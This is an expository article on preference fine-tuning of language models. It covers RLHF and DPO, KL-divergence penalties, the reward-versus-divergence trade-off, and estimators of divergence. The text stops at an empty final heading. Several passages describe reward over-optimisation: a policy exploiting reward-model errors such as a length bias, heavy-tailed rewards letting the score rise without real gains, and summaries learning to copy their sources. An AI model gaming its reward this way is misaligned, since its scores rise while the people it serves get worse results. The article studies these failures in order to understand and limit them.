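# Alignment versus Stability in Fine-Tuning Language Models on Human Preferences

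## Preference fine-tuning and why a model is kept near its base

Preference fine-tuning is the stage of training in which developers adjust a language model to give answers that people prefer. People read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Training on many such comparisons makes the model more helpful, but it also moves it away from the original model, which already had a wide range of knowledge and skills. A model that changes too little learns little from the comparisons, but one that changes too much can exploit errors in the preference data, lose abilities that the comparisons never tested, or give much the same answer every time. Most methods therefore keep the model near its starting point, and much research concerns how closely to keep it there.

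### One prompt through the pipeline

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes models trained to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. In one sample post, a 20-year-old man is nervous about his first real date, which is the next day. He and the girl are cycling to the beach, and he wants to know what to bring and what to do there.

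Training starts with a pretrained model, which has learned to predict the next token across a huge body of text, mostly from the internet. The model continues whatever text it is given, and a summary is only one of many things that might follow a Reddit post. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained model from Meta, completing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It gave the right name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the rights of plant breeders.

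Supervised fine-tuning narrows this down. Developers collect good answers and train the model to predict them token by token, just as in pretraining. Stiennon and colleagues had plenty to hand, because Reddit users often add a summary to their own long posts; after filtering, the team kept 123,169 posts. Their supervised model, with 6.7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), reduced the beach post to a date with a girl he had met a few days before, plus his two questions. That is accurate enough, though it leaves out that this is his first date. The model at this point, just before preference training, is the *base model*. (Many writers, Lambert among them, keep that name for the pretrained model.)

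Next, a labeller sees the post with two summaries and picks the better one. Suppose one is the summary above, and the other mentions that this is his first ever date, that they are cycling and that he is a bit nervous. The team's model wrote the second summary after preference training. If the labeller picks it, the dataset gains an entry containing the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. The entry doesn't record why the labeller chose that summary or how close the choice was.

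Labellers often disagree. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to produce data for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method was later used for ChatGPT. The contractors had all passed a screening test, but they agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. They ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which yielded 6 to 36 pairs, and the training set covered 33,000 prompts.

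Language models now do much of this labelling, a shift that Song (2026) describes in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*. Model judges are cheaper than human ones and easier to scale, but they have their own biases and tend to favour longer answers, the answer in first position, and text from their own model family.

### From choices to scores

Most methods assume that each response has a hidden score, its reward, and that the gap between two rewards fixes the odds of a labeller's choice. This is the Bradley-Terry model. For a prompt $x$ and two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ with rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$,

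$$\Pr(\text{the labeller picks } y_1) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give each response a 50% chance of winning. A reward gap of 1 gives the better one a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives it 88%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Only the gap matters. Adding 100 to both rewards changes nothing, so the zero point is arbitrary.

If every pair had the same gap, the contractors' 73% agreement would imply a gap of roughly 1.6, because two labellers agree that often when each picks the better response about 84% of the time. Reading the 73% as a typical gap of 1 would therefore be too low.

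A preference model that gives each response a single score fails to fit real choices in at least two ways, according to the survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026). Preferences can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, when a different quality decides each comparison. Labellers also want different things, and a single score cannot represent those differences.

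There are two ways to train a model on the comparisons. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a second network, the *reward model*, to estimate the hidden score. Developers usually start from a copy of the supervised model and replace its output layer with one that produces a single number. They then train this network to score chosen responses above rejected ones, using the loss $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ on each pair. The loss is 0.31 when the chosen response leads by 1 and 1.31 when it trails by 1. Next, the language model writes new summaries of the beach post and thousands of others, and the reward model scores them without human input. A reinforcement learning algorithm, classically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then makes high-scoring text more likely.

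Direct methods do not use a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), showed that training with a simple classification loss on the pairs can serve the same goal. DPO raises the probability of the chosen summary relative to the rejected one. It measures both changes from the probabilities that a frozen copy of the starting model assigns. The model trains on a fixed list of pairs and generates no text during training.

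Either route is now usually one of several training stages. The 2026 recipes that Lambert describes often add reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, and some run many rounds of training.

### How far a model has moved

For the purposes of training, a language model is a *policy*: a rule that assigns, for each prompt, a probability to every possible response. The *reference model* is the frozen copy against which developers compare the policy, usually the supervised fine-tuned model, and at the start of training the two are normally identical. The standard gauge of how far they have since drifted apart is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio of their probabilities:

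$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \, \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference model gives each 50%, and after training the policy gives A 90% and B 10%. A is now 1.8 times as likely as before (a log-ratio of 0.59), and B is a fifth as likely (−1.61). Weighting these log-ratios by how often the policy produces each response gives a KL divergence of 0.9 × 0.59 − 0.1 × 1.61 = 0.37.

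The unit is the *nat*, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit, equal to about 1.44 bits. A log-ratio of one nat means the policy makes a response about 2.7 times as likely as the reference model does. Nats add up quickly over a long response. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) steered one of their models to a divergence of 10 nats on continuations of 24 tokens. That is 0.42 nats per token, so a typical token was about 1.5 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model, and a typical whole continuation was about 22,000 times as likely.

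KL divergence is not a true distance, though researchers often call it one, because its value depends on which model's probabilities weight the average. The three cases below show the divergence in nats in both directions for the two-response example.

| Reference model (A, B) | Policy (A, B) | Weighted by the policy | Weighted by the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 90%, 10% | 0.37 | 0.51 |
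| 50%, 50% | 100%, 0% | 0.69 | infinite |
| 99.9%, 0.1% | 50%, 50% | 2.76 | 0.69 |

Preference training normally uses the version weighted by the policy. With this version, the penalty is small when the policy stops producing something, such as 0.69 nats for dropping B altogether in the second row. The penalty is much larger when the policy starts producing something that the reference model almost never produced, as in the third row.

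### What stability means

*Stability* has three meanings in this literature. Rafailov and colleagues call DPO stable because training runs smoothly, without the delicate tuning that reinforcement learning tends to need. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) uses *stability*, in contrast to "plasticity", to mean that a model keeps the abilities it had. A limit on KL divergence provides stability in a narrower sense, by keeping the model's output probabilities close to those of the reference model.

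In the conflict between alignment and stability, "stability" means staying close to the base model and keeping its abilities and the variety of its answers. Whether training runs smoothly is a separate matter, better called *training stability*, because a run can go smoothly and still produce a worse model.

Models that stay closer to the reference model tend to forget less. Lambert reports experiments in which divergence on the new task predicted forgetting of old ones well. But a model can diverge without forgetting anything. If it opens every reply with "Certainly", where the reference model did so once in a hundred replies, that habit alone adds 4.6 nats to the divergence. Developers also usually measure divergence on the prompts they train on, and a small value on English chat does not guarantee that the model has kept its ability to translate French.

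### Reasons for staying close, and the price

A reward model estimates human preferences, and its estimates are reliable only for text similar to its training data. Stiennon and colleagues trained theirs on comparisons from a fairly narrow range of summaries. As a policy moves away from that range, it writes summaries unlike any the labellers judged, but the reward model still scores them. When it scores a poor summary too highly, training pushes the policy to write more like it.

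The team found one such error, a bias towards longer summaries, by having people make small edits that improved a summary. When the improvement also made the summary shorter, human evaluators preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, while the largest reward model they tested this way scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. While the policy stays near the reference model, a bias like this might only lengthen the summaries a little. With much more optimisation, such errors let the reward keep rising while people like the results less, which researchers call over-optimisation. Direct methods have no separate reward model whose errors the policy could exploit, but their fixed preference pairs also cover only part of what the policy can write.

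Developers can instead gather new comparisons as the policy changes. Ziegler and colleagues did this, retraining the reward model 19 times during a run. It seemed to help with summarisation but made no clear difference on simpler style tasks. They also found the setup hard to debug and label quality hard to maintain.

Fresh labels do not help if they reward the wrong thing, as happened in the same project. Its summarisation models learned to copy, taking 71% of their sentences whole from the source on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. Labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones 96% and 84% of the time, perhaps because the instructions stressed accuracy and copying is quick to check. When the same training began from a supervised fine-tuned model, the models copied only 6% and 30% of their sentences, so the starting point clearly affected the result. It is debatable whether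 copying less was better, since labellers liked the copying models more and the copied summaries contained fewer false statements.

The other reason to keep a model near its base is that preference data tests only part of what the model can do. The InstructGPT prompts were over 96% English, and more than half asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming. Comparing two short stories doesn't measure reading comprehension or French translation, but the model uses the same parameters for all three, so an update that improves its stories may damage the other skills without labellers noticing. Ouyang and colleagues saw scores fall on public tests of both skills, an example of what they call an "alignment tax". Rafailov and colleagues add that staying close to the base preserves variety, since a policy trained to maximize reward without this constraint can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

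A policy kept too close to the reference model retains that model's faults. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to its supervised baseline in 73.4% of comparisons. In the summarisation project, they gave full marks to 45% of the summaries from the largest preference-trained model and to 20% of those from the supervised model of the same size. A policy held at zero nats would have made none of these gains. Staying close does the most harm where the reference model almost never gives the answer that people want. The third row of the table is such a case if B is the good answer. The divergence is the same 2.76 nats if B is nonsense that the reward model wrongly scores highly, because KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved and not whether it has improved.

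In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues introduced a penalty on this divergence into the preference training of language models. They subtracted a multiple of the log-ratio from the reward. The idea came from Natasha Jaques and colleagues, whose *Sequence Tutor* (2016) trained a model to maximise a reward while keeping close to the original sequence model. In Ziegler's style tasks, labellers judged only whether a passage was cheerful or vivid, so the team also relied on the penalty to keep the passage coherent and on topic.

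## The objective that charges for departing from the reference

With the penalty that Ziegler and colleagues introduced, the policy should maximise, for each prompt $x$,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

which Raheja and Pochhi give as the standard objective of RLHF. The first term is the policy's mean reward. The second is its divergence from the reference model in nats, times a coefficient β that the developers choose. So β is a price, in units of reward per nat. At β = 1, a policy that moves 3 nats away has to raise its mean reward by more than 3 before it beats the reference model, which pays no penalty.

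The price means something only relative to the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward and doubling β leaves the best policy unchanged, so a β of 0.1 may be strict with one reward model and lax with another. (Some papers define β the other way up, as a weight on the reward, so that a larger β means a weaker penalty.)

### The best policy at a given price

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, so its mean reward is 0.5. A policy that always answers C gets a reward of 2, but its KL divergence from the reference model is log(1/0.1) = 2.30 nats. At β = 1, its objective is 2 − 2.30 = −0.30, which is lower than the reference model's 0.5.

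The best policy lies somewhere in between, and a little algebra finds it. Mean reward and KL divergence are both averages over the policy's own responses, so they fit under one sum (leaving out $x$):

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

Since $r(y)$ equals $\beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

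This is nearly a KL divergence between the policy and the quantities in the denominator. The only obstacle is that those quantities do not add up to 1. Call their sum $Z$ and divide each of them by it:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The term $\beta \log Z$ is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match. The unique best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, which gives each response its reference probability times $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

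At β = 1 the three products are 0.60, 0.30 × 2.72 = 0.82 and 0.10 × 7.39 = 0.74, which add up to 2.15. Dividing each by that sum gives 28% for A, 38% for B and 34% for C. Mean reward rises to 1.06, the divergence is 0.30 nats, and the objective is 0.77, compared with 0.50 for the reference model.

The same equation shows that any other policy falls short of the best score by exactly β times its divergence from $\pi^*$, a result that *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) states in terms of the policy's "regret". Always answering C falls short by log(1/0.34) = 1.07, which is the gap between 0.77 and −0.30. Adding 100 to every reward multiplies all the products and $Z$ by the same factor, so the arbitrary zero point of Bradley-Terry rewards does not affect $\pi^*$.

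Physicists know $\pi^*$ as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. As Dymetman (2026) recounts in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, control theorists published the same form in the 2000s, and researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

### Lowering the price

The table follows the best policy as β falls. Its last column gives the reward gained per nat since the row above.

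| β | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 2) | Mean reward | KL (nats) | Reward per extra nat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.50 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 44% | 36% | 20% | 0.76 | 0.07 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 28% | 38% | 34% | 1.06 | 0.30 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 7% | 27% | 66% | 1.59 | 1.06 | 0.68 |
| 0.25 | 0.2% | 5% | 95% | 1.94 | 2.02 | 0.37 |
| Towards 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.00 | 2.30 | 0.20 |

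As β decreases, B, the middling answer, first becomes more common and then less common. A response becomes more common as long as its reward is above the policy's current mean reward. B's reward is 1, and the mean passes 1 when β is about 1.1.

Plotting mean reward against KL for every β gives the *trade-off curve*, the highest mean reward attainable at each distance from the reference model. The slope of the curve at any point equals the β that produces that point. If the slope were greater than β, moving the policy slightly further from the reference would improve the objective, and if it were smaller, moving slightly closer would. This is why each rate in the last column lies between the β of its own row and the β of the row above.

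The algebra confirms this. Write $\lambda$ for $1/\beta$, and $R$ and $K$ for the mean reward and divergence of the best policy. Its objective is $R - K/\lambda = (\log Z)/\lambda$, so $K = \lambda R - \log Z$. Differentiating with respect to $\lambda$ gives

$$\frac{dK}{d\lambda} = R + \lambda\frac{dR}{d\lambda} - \frac{d\log Z}{d\lambda} = \lambda\frac{dR}{d\lambda},$$

because the derivative of $\log Z$ is $R$ itself. Hence $dR/dK = 1/\lambda = \beta$. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, obtains the same slope for any bounded reward.

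Each additional nat of KL therefore adds less reward than the one before. The first small shifts away from the reference add almost no KL, because a slight shift in probabilities changes mean reward in proportion to the shift but changes KL only in proportion to its square. The curve ends at 2.30 nats, the negative logarithm of C's reference probability. If the reference model produced C only once in a million responses, the curve would end at 13.8 nats.

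### The square-root law

Real prompts have vastly more than three possible responses, and a reward model spreads its scores over a continuous range. Suppose that the scores of the reference model's responses follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Multiplying that distribution by $e^{r/\beta}$ changes its exponent to

$$-\frac{(r-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{r}{\beta} = -\frac{\big(r-\mu-\sigma^2/\beta\big)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}.$$

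The scores are still normal, with the same spread, but their mean has risen by $\sigma^2/\beta$. Two normal distributions of equal spread whose means lie a distance $d$ apart have a KL divergence of $d^2/2\sigma^2$, here $\sigma^2/2\beta^2$. (The divergence between the two sets of scores equals the divergence between the two policies, because the log-ratio of a response depends only on its reward.) Eliminating β leaves

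$$\text{gain in mean reward} = \sigma\sqrt{2K}.$$

A gain of one standard deviation requires half a nat of divergence from the reference model, a gain of two requires 2 nats, and a gain of four requires 8. Ziegler and colleagues steered one of their models to 10 nats, which would allow a gain of at most about 4.5 standard deviations. The reference model would reach that score about once in 250,000 responses. Even the three-response example comes close to the law. Its rewards have a standard deviation of 0.67 under the reference model, so the law predicts a gain of 0.98 at 1.06 nats, and the table shows 1.09.

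The formula also implies that, for a fixed β, the best policy moves furthest from the reference on prompts where the reward model's scores for the reference model's answers vary most. At β = 1, the divergence is 2 nats for a prompt whose scores have a standard deviation of 2, but only an eighth of a nat for a prompt with a standard deviation of 0.5.

No training algorithm can beat this rate if the scores are normal. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a short proof that essentially uses the best objective value as a limit. With normal scores, $\beta\log Z$ equals $\mu + \sigma^2/2\beta$, so every policy's gain is at most $\beta K + \sigma^2/2\beta$. This holds for any $\beta$, and the limit is tightest at $\beta = \sigma/\sqrt{2K}$, where the two terms are equal and add up to $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For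 Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extends this limit to any reward whose tails are no fatter than a normal distribution's, with $\sigma$ as a suitable measure of width, though the gain for such a reward may be smaller than the limit.

### Rewards that are not normal

The law fails at large budgets when the reward has a maximum, because the gain cannot grow indefinitely. In the example, the gain never exceeds 1.5, however many nats the developers allow. Pass/fail rewards, which are common in training on mathematics and code, always limit the gain in this way.

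If the reward has slightly fatter tails than a normal distribution, so that very high scores are somewhat more common, Mroueh's limit gains an extra term proportional to $K$, and at large $K$ the mean reward can rise by more than the square root allows. With heavy tails, which shrink more slowly than any exponential, there is no limit. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, for any mean reward, some policy then reaches it at a divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

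Suppose the reference model produces a response scoring 1,000 once in a million times, and a policy produces it once in a thousand. Mean reward rises by about 1, and the KL divergence is only 0.006 nats. Now suppose the reference model also produces a response scoring a million once in a trillion times. A policy that produces it once in a million times gets the same increase in mean reward with a divergence of about 0.00001 nats. If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, that increase would require a divergence of half a nat. When the distribution has heavy tails, the policy can get similar increases from ever higher scores with very little divergence. If those scores come from errors in the reward model, the increase reflects no real improvement, and the KL penalty remains close to zero.

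Kwa and colleagues did not find fat tails in the reward models they tested. They scored 16,000 short texts sampled from Llama 7B-chat with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha, and the scores were roughly normal. They also searched directly for token sequences with extreme scores. The best one was so improbable under Llama that a policy using it 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in reward. These results are reassuring about this reward model, but roughly normal scores do not guarantee that its errors are harmless, and a later reward model could have fatter tails.

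The square-root law also applies only to the score that training optimises. When that score comes from $M$ human comparisons, Aouad and colleagues show that the gain in true reward has a second limit, $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$, where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Even with $p$ at its maximum of 1, a dataset of 600 comparisons supports about 7 nats of useful movement away from the reference, and a dataset of 300,000 supports about 13. Having 500 times as much data therefore raises the limit on the gain by little more than a third.

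### What the optimum keeps and what it rules out

Because $\pi^*$ multiplies reference probabilities, it never produces a response whose reference probability is zero, no matter how high the reward. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) makes the same point about the limit where the penalty vanishes, in which the optimum maximises reward only among responses that the reference model can already give. A language model normally assigns every token some probability, so exact zeros are rare, but very small probabilities are common and take a large reward advantage to overcome. A response that the reference model produces a million times less often than its usual answer needs a reward 13.8β higher to become equally likely under $\pi^*$. Supervised fine-tuning can help by making good answers more likely before the penalty applies.

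Responses with equal rewards keep the ratio they had under the reference model, since both get the same multiplier. If C stood for two answers with reference probabilities of 8% and 2%, the first would remain four times as common as the second at every β. This is a benefit of the penalty, because without it, a policy that always repeats one correct answer scores as well under a pass/fail reward as a policy that gives a hundred different correct answers. Dymetman shows that even a tiny penalty breaks this tie. As β approaches zero, the best policy approaches the reference model with its failing answers removed and the relative probabilities of the others unchanged.

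The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of choosing the higher-reward response over the other by $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$, where the gap is the difference between their rewards. A gap of 1 corresponds to labellers choosing the better response 73% of the time. At β = 0.1, that gap multiplies the odds by 22,000, so a modest majority preference among labellers can become an almost total preference in the policy.

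Developers could also replace the penalty with a hard limit on divergence, asking for the highest mean reward within, say, 0.30 nats. The answer is the same policy that β = 1 gives, because a policy that earned more reward at no greater divergence would also have a higher penalised objective, and the β = 1 policy would not be the best. Conversely, as *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) sets out, the best policy under a limit that binds is $\pi^*$ for whichever β makes the divergence equal to the limit, because mean reward is linear in the policy's probabilities and the set of policies within the limit is convex. A limit above 2.30 nats would not bind in the example, because the policy could answer C every time and stay within it.

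Penalizing departure from the reference and setting a budget for it therefore trace the same curve of reward against departure. Other ways of raising reward can match this curve but not exceed it. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) plots such a curve for another three-response example, where sampling several responses and keeping the highest-scoring one falls visibly below the curve.

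A developer cannot tell from β alone how good the resulting policy will be or how far it will move from the reference model. If rewards are normally distributed, doubling their spread quadruples the divergence when β is fixed. With a fixed divergence budget, the same change doubles β instead. The β needed for a given result also depends on the reference model. For a pass/fail reward, Dymetman calculates that getting 90% of responses to pass takes a β of 0.23 if the reference model passes 10% of the time, but roughly 0.45 if it passes half the time.

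### What training reaches

The results so far describe the best policy among all possible ones. A real run adjusts the parameters of one network using a limited number of sampled responses, and may end at a different policy. Suppose C is rarely sampled during a short run, and the policy shifts probability from A to B while leaving C at 10%. With 24% on A and 66% on B, it is 0.30 nats from the reference, the same as the optimum at β = 1, but its mean reward is 0.86 instead of 1.06.

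Dymetman separates two causes of such shortfalls. The network may be unable to represent the optimum, or training may fail to find it. To show the first, he built a toy model that generates three tokens from a vocabulary of three. A sequence passes if its first and last tokens match, as they do in nine of the 27 possible sequences. The base model passes about 35% of the time. The policy, however, could condition each token only on the one before it, so it could not use the first token when choosing the last.

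At low β the ideal policy would spread its probability over all nine passing sequences. The trained policy instead passed by repeating a single token, which was easier. At β = 0.2 it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences made of one repeated token, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on just one of them. This policy could not both pass and stay varied, so it lost variety when the lower β made passing worth more than variety.

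Dymetman then gave the policy enough memory to represent the optimum. Training from the base model still collapsed at low β, because the early updates favoured passing so strongly that the policy settled on a few sequences before it could spread out. Starting from a policy already trained at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse. The way β is lowered during training can therefore affect the result, although the formula for the optimum contains only the final β.

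Even models as tiny as these do not always fail. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, to train a policy to choose among 100 actions, with two separate groups of actions earning the same reward. The policy kept using both groups at every positive β they tried. They still expect reinforcement learning on a model's own samples to narrow its outputs in general, because of how it optimises, not because of its objective. They also note that developers rarely train to convergence. Since every run starts at the reference model, a policy may stay close to it because training stopped early, even with no penalty.

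## Measuring distance and drawing the trade-off curve

KL divergence is easy to calculate exactly when there are only three possible responses, but a language model can write too many to list, so developers estimate it. They sample responses from the policy, compute each response's log-probability under both models, and average the differences. Both models assign probabilities one token at a time, so the log-ratio of a whole response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens.

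### Three estimators

This simple average has an awkward property. Many of its terms are negative, and with few samples the total can be negative too, although a KL divergence never is. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a blog post, compared it with two alternatives, one of which many training libraries now use. Write $\rho$ for a sampled token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. The three estimators are

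$$k_1 = -\log\rho, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac12(\log\rho)^2, \qquad k_3 = (\rho-1)-\log\rho.$$

Suppose training doubles the probability of one token from 0.2 to 0.4 and shrinks all the others in proportion, from a total of 0.8 to 0.6. Then $\rho$ is 0.5 for the first token and 1.33 for any other. The true divergence at this position is 0.105 nats.

| | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token that rose from 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.693 | 0.240 | 0.193 |
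| Any other token | −0.288 | 0.041 | 0.046 |
| Average over the policy's samples | 0.105 | 0.121 | 0.105 |
| Standard deviation | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

k1 has the right average, but single values lie far from it. k2 is never negative and varies much less, but here its average is 16% too high. k3 has the right average and the smallest spread. Its extra term, $\rho - 1$, averages zero over the policy's own samples and is low where k1 is high, so it cancels much of the noise. k3 can't be negative, because $\log\rho$ never exceeds $\rho-1$.

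Schulman tested all three estimators on pairs of normal distributions. At a true divergence of 0.005 nats, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true value, compared with 1.42 times for k2 and k3, and k2 was only 0.2% too high on average. At 0.5 nats, k2 was 25% too high on average, and k1 was not much noisier than k3. He concluded that k3 appeared to be strictly better.

k3 can be much worse than k1 for language models that have moved far from the reference model. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, trained GPT-2 with DPO to write positive film reviews and applied the estimators to whole responses. With one sample for each of 512 prompts, k1 gave 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, and k3 gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. k3 is still unbiased in theory, and they attribute its low average to numerical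 instability. Its standard deviation is large because the policy occasionally writes a negative review that was far more probable under the reference model, which makes $\rho$ huge. If $\rho$ is 1,000, k1 is −6.9 and k3 is 992. Libraries usually apply k3 one token at a time, which should make such extremes rarer.

A better option needs no extra samples. At each position, both models give a probability for every token in the vocabulary, so one can calculate the divergence there exactly and add up the results across positions. The total still depends on the responses sampled from the policy, but it is never negative, and Amini and colleagues prove that its variance is no higher than k1's. In their test, its standard deviation was 0.11, about what k1 would have with twice as many samples.

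The exact calculation also helped in training. The team trained 18 models with each method, at β between 0.01 and 0.1, and the runs that used the exact calculation produced 76% of the best combinations of reward and divergence. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) reports no measurable gain from the full method over a simpler exact per-token calculation, so the benefit may depend on the setting. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) show in *A Comedy of Estimators* that an estimator can have the right average but the wrong gradient, so an estimator that measures divergence well does not always work well as a training penalty.

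All these estimators assume that the policy wrote the text. On text from any other source, k3 estimates neither direction of the divergence, according to the PyTorch manual page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*. This matters for direct methods, whose training data usually comes from other models or from people. In the earlier example, where training moved a policy from 50% to 90% on response A, the divergence was 0.37 nats, but the average log-ratio would be 0.59 on a dataset containing only A and −1.61 on one containing only B.

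### Why reported figures rarely compare

Some papers report divergence per response and others per token. At 0.05 nats per token, the divergence is 1.2 nats over a 24-token continuation and 50 nats over a 1,000-token answer. Averaging per token does not remove the effect of length. If a policy is 10 nats from its reference over 100 tokens, and then learns to add another 100 tokens that the reference model would have written anyway, its per-token figure halves from 0.1 to 0.05, although the total divergence is still 10 nats.

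The choice of reference matters just as much. Rafailov and colleagues measured from a supervised fine-tuned model. Shah and colleagues measured from the model their reinforcement learning started with, which was pretrained in some runs and instruction-tuned in others. Adding up the divergences of the training stages does not convert one kind of figure into the other. Suppose a pretrained model answers A 10% of the time, the supervised model 50% and the final policy 90%. The two steps are 0.51 and 0.37 nats, which add up to 0.88, but the final policy is 1.76 nats from the pretrained model. Papers should also state which direction of the divergence they report.

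Reported divergences are also averages over a set of prompts, so an average of 1 nat could mean 1 nat on every prompt, or 100 nats on one prompt in a hundred and zero on the rest. During training, the penalty applies only to prompts in the training set. On other prompts, only the parameters that all prompts share limit how far the policy moves. Measuring divergence on prompts from other domains would reveal some of that movement.

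Rare behaviour is hard to detect even on the training prompts. As with heavy-tailed rewards, rare behaviour adds almost nothing to the divergence, and a few dozen samples per prompt will probably not contain it. A low divergence is therefore weak evidence that nothing important has changed, so developers test the model's abilities and the variety of its outputs separately.

### Curves from training runs

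Each trained policy gives one point on a plot of reward against divergence. To draw a curve, developers train several policies with different values of β, or plot the checkpoints (saved copies) of a single run, and keep the points that no other point beats on both measures. Apart from sampling noise, this frontier can only lie on or below the true trade-off curve. The selection also favours methods with more runs, since forty noisy points will include more that look good by chance than ten will.

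Rafailov and colleagues drew the best-known plot of this kind in 2023. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large on IMDb film reviews, then trained it to continue the openings of reviews positively. They used a sentiment classifier both to choose the preferred response in each training pair and as the true reward. They did 22 runs in total. The PPO runs had target divergences of 3, 6, 9 or 12 nats, the DPO runs used a β of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 5, and the rest used simpler baselines. Every 100 steps, they measured average reward and divergence per response on test prompts.

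DPO earned more reward than PPO at every divergence, even when PPO trained on the classifier's own scores instead of a learned reward model. Errors in a reward model cannot explain that gap, so PPO must have optimised the shared objective less well. But the experiment covered only one simple task, one small model and four settings of β. The classifier's score was also the true reward, so a higher score always counted as an improvement, and the plot contains no information about over-optimisation.

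Plotting checkpoints has a further problem, because divergence can overshoot during training. In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 on a similar film review task. Under ordinary RLHF, divergence rose too far and then fell as training converged. A developer who stops a run when divergence reaches a limit might therefore stop during the overshoot, before the policy settles at a better point. The paper's method, which spreads the reward over the tokens of a response instead of giving it all at the end, followed a smoother path and earned more reward at almost every level of divergence.

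### The ideal curve

A plot of trained models shows which method did better but not how much more improvement is possible. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) estimates the true curve without training anything. The best policy at a given β is the reference model reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$, so the curve can be estimated by sampling responses from the reference model, scoring them and applying those weights. Ten samples containing six of response A (reward 0), three of B (reward 1) and one of C (reward 2) would reproduce the earlier three-response table exactly. At most, the method can put all the weight on the best sample, so $n$ samples cannot trace the curve beyond a distance of $\log n$ nats, which is 6.9 for 1,000 samples.

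They also prove an exact formula for the height of the curve. Taking logarithms in the formula for $\pi^*$ gives $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant. Averaging this under $\pi^*$, then under the reference model, and subtracting removes the constant:

$$\text{gain in mean reward} = \beta\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi^*)\big].$$

In the three-response example at β = 1, the two divergences are 0.297 and 0.268, which add up to the gain of 0.56. This equality holds for any distribution of rewards, unlike the square-root law.

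The team compared several methods with the ideal curve on a safety task and a summarisation task. PPO, GRPO and DPO all fell well short of it, and the method that came close involves no training. DPO had beaten PPO in 2023, but that comparison did not show how far either was from the optimum.

### Best-of-n as a yardstick

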